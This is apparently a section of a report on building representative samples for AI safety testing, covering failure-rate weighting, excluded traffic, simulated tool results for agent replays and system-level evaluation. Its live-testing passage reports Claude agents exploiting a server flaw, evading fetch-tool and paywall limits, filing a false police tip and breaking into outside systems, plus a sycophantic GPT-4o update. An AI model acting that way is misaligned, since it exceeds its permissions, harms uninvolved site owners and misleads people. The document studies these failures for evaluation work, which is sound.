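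## Which deployment should a sample represent, and how can it include agents?

A tester who wants a representative sample has to decide what it should represent. "Real use" could mean last month's conversations or next month's, and it could cover one product or everything that runs on a model. Psychologists who followed Brunswik had the same difficulty. Hoffrage and Hertwig (2006), in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, point out that any sample is representative of some populations and biased with respect to others. For example, a random sample of the 83 largest German cities is a poor sample of the 500 largest or the ten largest.

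This matters for the overconfidence experiments by Gigerenzer and colleagues, who randomly sampled German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The football cue was right about 90% of the time among cities of that size, but only 65% among those with more than 300,000.

Hoffrage tested the effect on confidence by asking Austrian students which of two US cities was larger. Some students got cities drawn at random from a long list, and others from a shorter list of larger cities.

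| Cities on the list | Average confidence | Answers correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200,000 inhabitants | 70.7% | 72.3% | −1.6 points |
| More than 400,000 inhabitants | 73.6% | 61.5% | 12.1 points |

Only ten students took each version, but the gap was similar among 40 others who saw pairs the experimenter had put together differently. Random sampling removed overconfidence with only one of the two lists.

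Hoffrage and Hertwig say they have no general solution, but they suggest several ways to get a good enough answer. A researcher can pick a small population and use all of it, such as every country in Africa, or build an artificial world and control what people see of it. Researchers can also measure how often people come across each thing, or use the situations that arise in daily life, as Brunswik did with the student in Berkeley. Chat logs combine these last two methods, since users choose the requests and the logs record how often each kind occurs. But the tester still has to choose which logs to use and how to count what is in them.

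### Messages, users or harm

Suppose a chatbot has 90 casual users, who each send 10 messages a month, and 10 heavy users, who each send 210. The heavy users then send 70% of the 3,000 monthly messages. Model A fails more often with heavy users, while model B fails equally often with everyone. Suppose also that a failure does ten times as much harm to a casual user as to a heavy user, because casual users are less likely to notice a mistake.

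| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with casual users | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Failure rate with heavy users | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Average over messages | 0.73% | 0.40% |
| Average over users | 0.19% | 0.40% |
| Harm per month (failures with casual users count ten times) | 30 | 44 |

B looks better if every message counts equally, while A looks better if every user counts equally or if we weight by harm. All of these figures are correct. The average over messages predicts the total number of failures, which a team that handles complaints needs to know. The average over users describes what a typical person will experience. The harm-weighted average is usually the most relevant to a decision about release, but someone has to estimate the harm, and people will disagree about the factor of ten.

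A developer can calculate all three from the same logs if they record which messages belong to the same user. Williams and colleagues published only per-message rates, so readers can't tell whether the failures were spread across many users or concentrated in a few.

### Conversations that never reach the sample

The conversations in that study came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded several other kinds of use, and each exclusion could remove situations that matter.

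| Excluded | What the sample probably lacks |
|---|---|
| Users who opted out | People who are more careful about privacy |
| Temporary Chats | Subjects that users don't want to keep a record of |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Work with companies' confidential material |
| The API, which lets other companies build on the model | Products with their own instructions and tools |
| Conversations with attached files | Long documents, and any instructions hidden in them |
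| Codex and OpenAI's own staff | Agents that edit files and run commands |

Collecting more conversations from the same source wouldn't help. If the excluded conversations are a share *e* of all use, then:

overall rate = (1 − *e*) × rate in the sample + *e* × rate in the excluded use

Suppose a sample shows 10 failures per 100,000 replies, but it excludes 40% of use, and the model fails five times as often in that excluded use. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50, or 26 per 100,000. A very large sample with the same exclusions would estimate the rate in the included use precisely but provide no information about the rate in the excluded use.

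Some of these exclusions protect users' privacy, so a developer shouldn't simply drop them. The researchers left out attachments for technical reasons, and that exclusion should be easier to fix. They describe their rates as most representative of the filtered traffic. A developer who quotes such a rate for "ChatGPT", or for the model in general, claims more than the data support.

### Past use and future use

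A developer also has to choose a period to sample from. A long period covers seasonal changes, such as exams and holidays, while a short, recent one is closer to the conditions in which the new model will be used. Williams and colleagues chose long periods but later leaned towards recent data, because rates typically varied more within a release than between releases. The reverse was true for the categories that varied most.

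Some of the variation within a release is probably chance. The study used about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 from just over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if evenly spread. GPT-5.2's rate for self-harm was 5 per 100,000, so a typical week would contain one or two flagged replies, and a week with three would look like a sharp rise. Still, chance affects common kinds of misbehaviour less, and a forecast for "GPT-5.4" is really a forecast for a particular period. The researchers checked their forecast against two weeks in March 2026, which can't show how well it would have held in June.

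A developer who expects use to change can reweight old conversations. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations with an old model is about cancelling a subscription, and the developer expects this to rise to 1 in 100 because the new model can operate a web browser. A sample of a million old conversations contains about 100 of these, and each can count 100 times. But if no one asked the old model about cancelling subscriptions, there are no such conversations to reweight.

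Even the 100 old conversations may not represent how people will use the new model. People asked the old model how to cancel a subscription because it couldn't do it for them. They will give the new model a password and tell it to cancel the subscription. It could then cancel the wrong account or agree to a fee, and replaying the old conversations would not reveal either mistake. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method works when models' abilities jump suddenly. For a new ability, a developer has to invent the first situations or collect them from early testers.

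### Replaying an agent's work

In an ordinary chat, the model mostly receives the text of the conversation. An agent's situation also includes files, networks and other people's systems. A single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which may depend on or change something outside the conversation. A developer usually can't restore all of this to its earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

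OpenAI's solution is a tool simulator, a language model that writes the results that the agent's tool calls would have returned. Invented results are often unconvincing, so the company gave the simulator four aids:

1. **The original run.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result, and a similar call gets a similar result. This also reproduces accidents such as a service being down, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
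2. **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy in a container, an isolated environment where it can run commands that don't need a network and return the true output.
3. **A database of earlier tool calls and their results.** These come from other conversations and show what a real result looks like.
4. **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, but can't change anything.

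The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. GPT-5.5 took over sessions that had originally used GPT-5.4. A judge model saw the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

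This is a large improvement, and the judge was hard to fool because the researchers had alternated between improving the judge and the simulator for eight rounds. However, both were versions of GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed faults that another model or a programmer would notice. The researchers also drew their random sample only from sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code. OpenAI may not have the complete code for customers' projects, and it certainly wouldn't have it for everything else an agent can interact with.

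A realistic session doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions in the simulator, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal use. But a model that repeats its own work will often make the same tool calls as before, so the simulator can copy the recorded results. A new model might do something the old one never did, such as search a colleague's folder for a password. The simulator then has less of the original run to draw on and must generate more of the results itself. Accuracy matters most for a safety test in these cases. A stronger test would compare forecasts for a new model with its behaviour after release. Public chat logs are no substitute here, since they were least reliable for the failures most relevant to agents.

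### What live testing costs

The alternative is to let agents use the real internet. When Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project, AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic notes that this was AISI's standard practice in cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is.

Less dramatic tests can affect outsiders too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real systems:

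- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic considers the cases found so far much less serious than its earlier security incidents, with minimal real-world impact. But the people who ran these sites had not agreed to take part in a test. The last item on the list also suggests that read-only access needs care, since a model can misuse a tool that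 only fetches pages.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The suspension will last until the company is confident that it can control its agents. Anthropic also said that its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, according to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). This shortfall resembles the gap in Claude 4's training.

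A test meant to run offline can still reach real systems if its internet connection is left open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have had access. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

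These numbers show how much a rate for agents depends on the choice of population. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 per 100,000. Four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, the share was nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The models, tasks and definitions differ, so the rates need not match. But someone who wanted to make Claude look safe or dangerous could pick whichever rate suited them, and it would be true of some set of runs. For agents, the most informative denominator is often the number of runs in which the model had the opportunity to do harm.

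The suspension protects outsiders, but it also makes Anthropic's tests less like real use, where agents visit live websites. Simulators will have to replace those websites, and their accuracy is much less certain for the open web than for a folder of code.

### Testing a model or a whole system

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that testers often study the wrong object. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as:

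*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

*M* is the model, *S* is the scaffold (here including the instructions, memory, tools and user interface), and *C* is the context, such as who the users are and who checks the results. In their example, two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before recommending anything. The two systems behave differently, so testing the model alone can't show how safe either one is.

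They also examined 16 well-known tests and found that none measured whether a system helps users check its answers. Even WildBench, which draws on more than a million real chat logs, scores single replies against a checklist. A representative sample of situations is therefore not enough if the tester scores the wrong thing.

In an experiment with 180 transcripts, the researchers gave three models four scaffolds and rated how well each reply helped users check it, from 0 to 2. A scaffold designed for this purpose raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every scaffold. The effect of a scaffold depends on the model, so a company can't assume that a safeguard will still work after the company switches models.

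The experiment is small, and it isn't surprising that a model does better at something when its instructions ask for it. The experiment also measured a kind of helpfulness, not misconduct. OpenAI's forecasts are better evidence about misconduct, because their largest errors came mainly from the test environment.

One objection is that companies use a single model in thousands of products, and nobody can test them all. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that tests of models are easier to repeat and compare, and propose testing models with a fixed set of scaffolds. They also want developers to state which deployed systems their evidence covers. Another objection is that companies already measure their products directly. The researchers reply that clicks and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company, but not necessarily whether it serves its users. Their reply is supported by the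 sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which did well in a test with real users.

The formula shows only that a test of the model *could* be misleading, which is less than the paper's title suggests. How misleading the test is depends on how much behaviour changes with *S* and *C*. GPT-4o's score did not change at all, so testing it with one scaffold would have been enough for that measure. Much of *S* is also part of the situation in the sense used here, because instructions, memory and tool results all reach the model as input. A tester can sample them along with the users' messages, as replaying a product's logs does for that product.

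A sample of inputs doesn't show what happens after the model responds. A dangerous answer could kill someone if it goes straight to a patient, but may do no harm if a pharmacist reviews every recommendation. A forecast of how often the model gives dangerous answers could be right for both systems, but each operator would still need to measure how many of those answers its checks catch.
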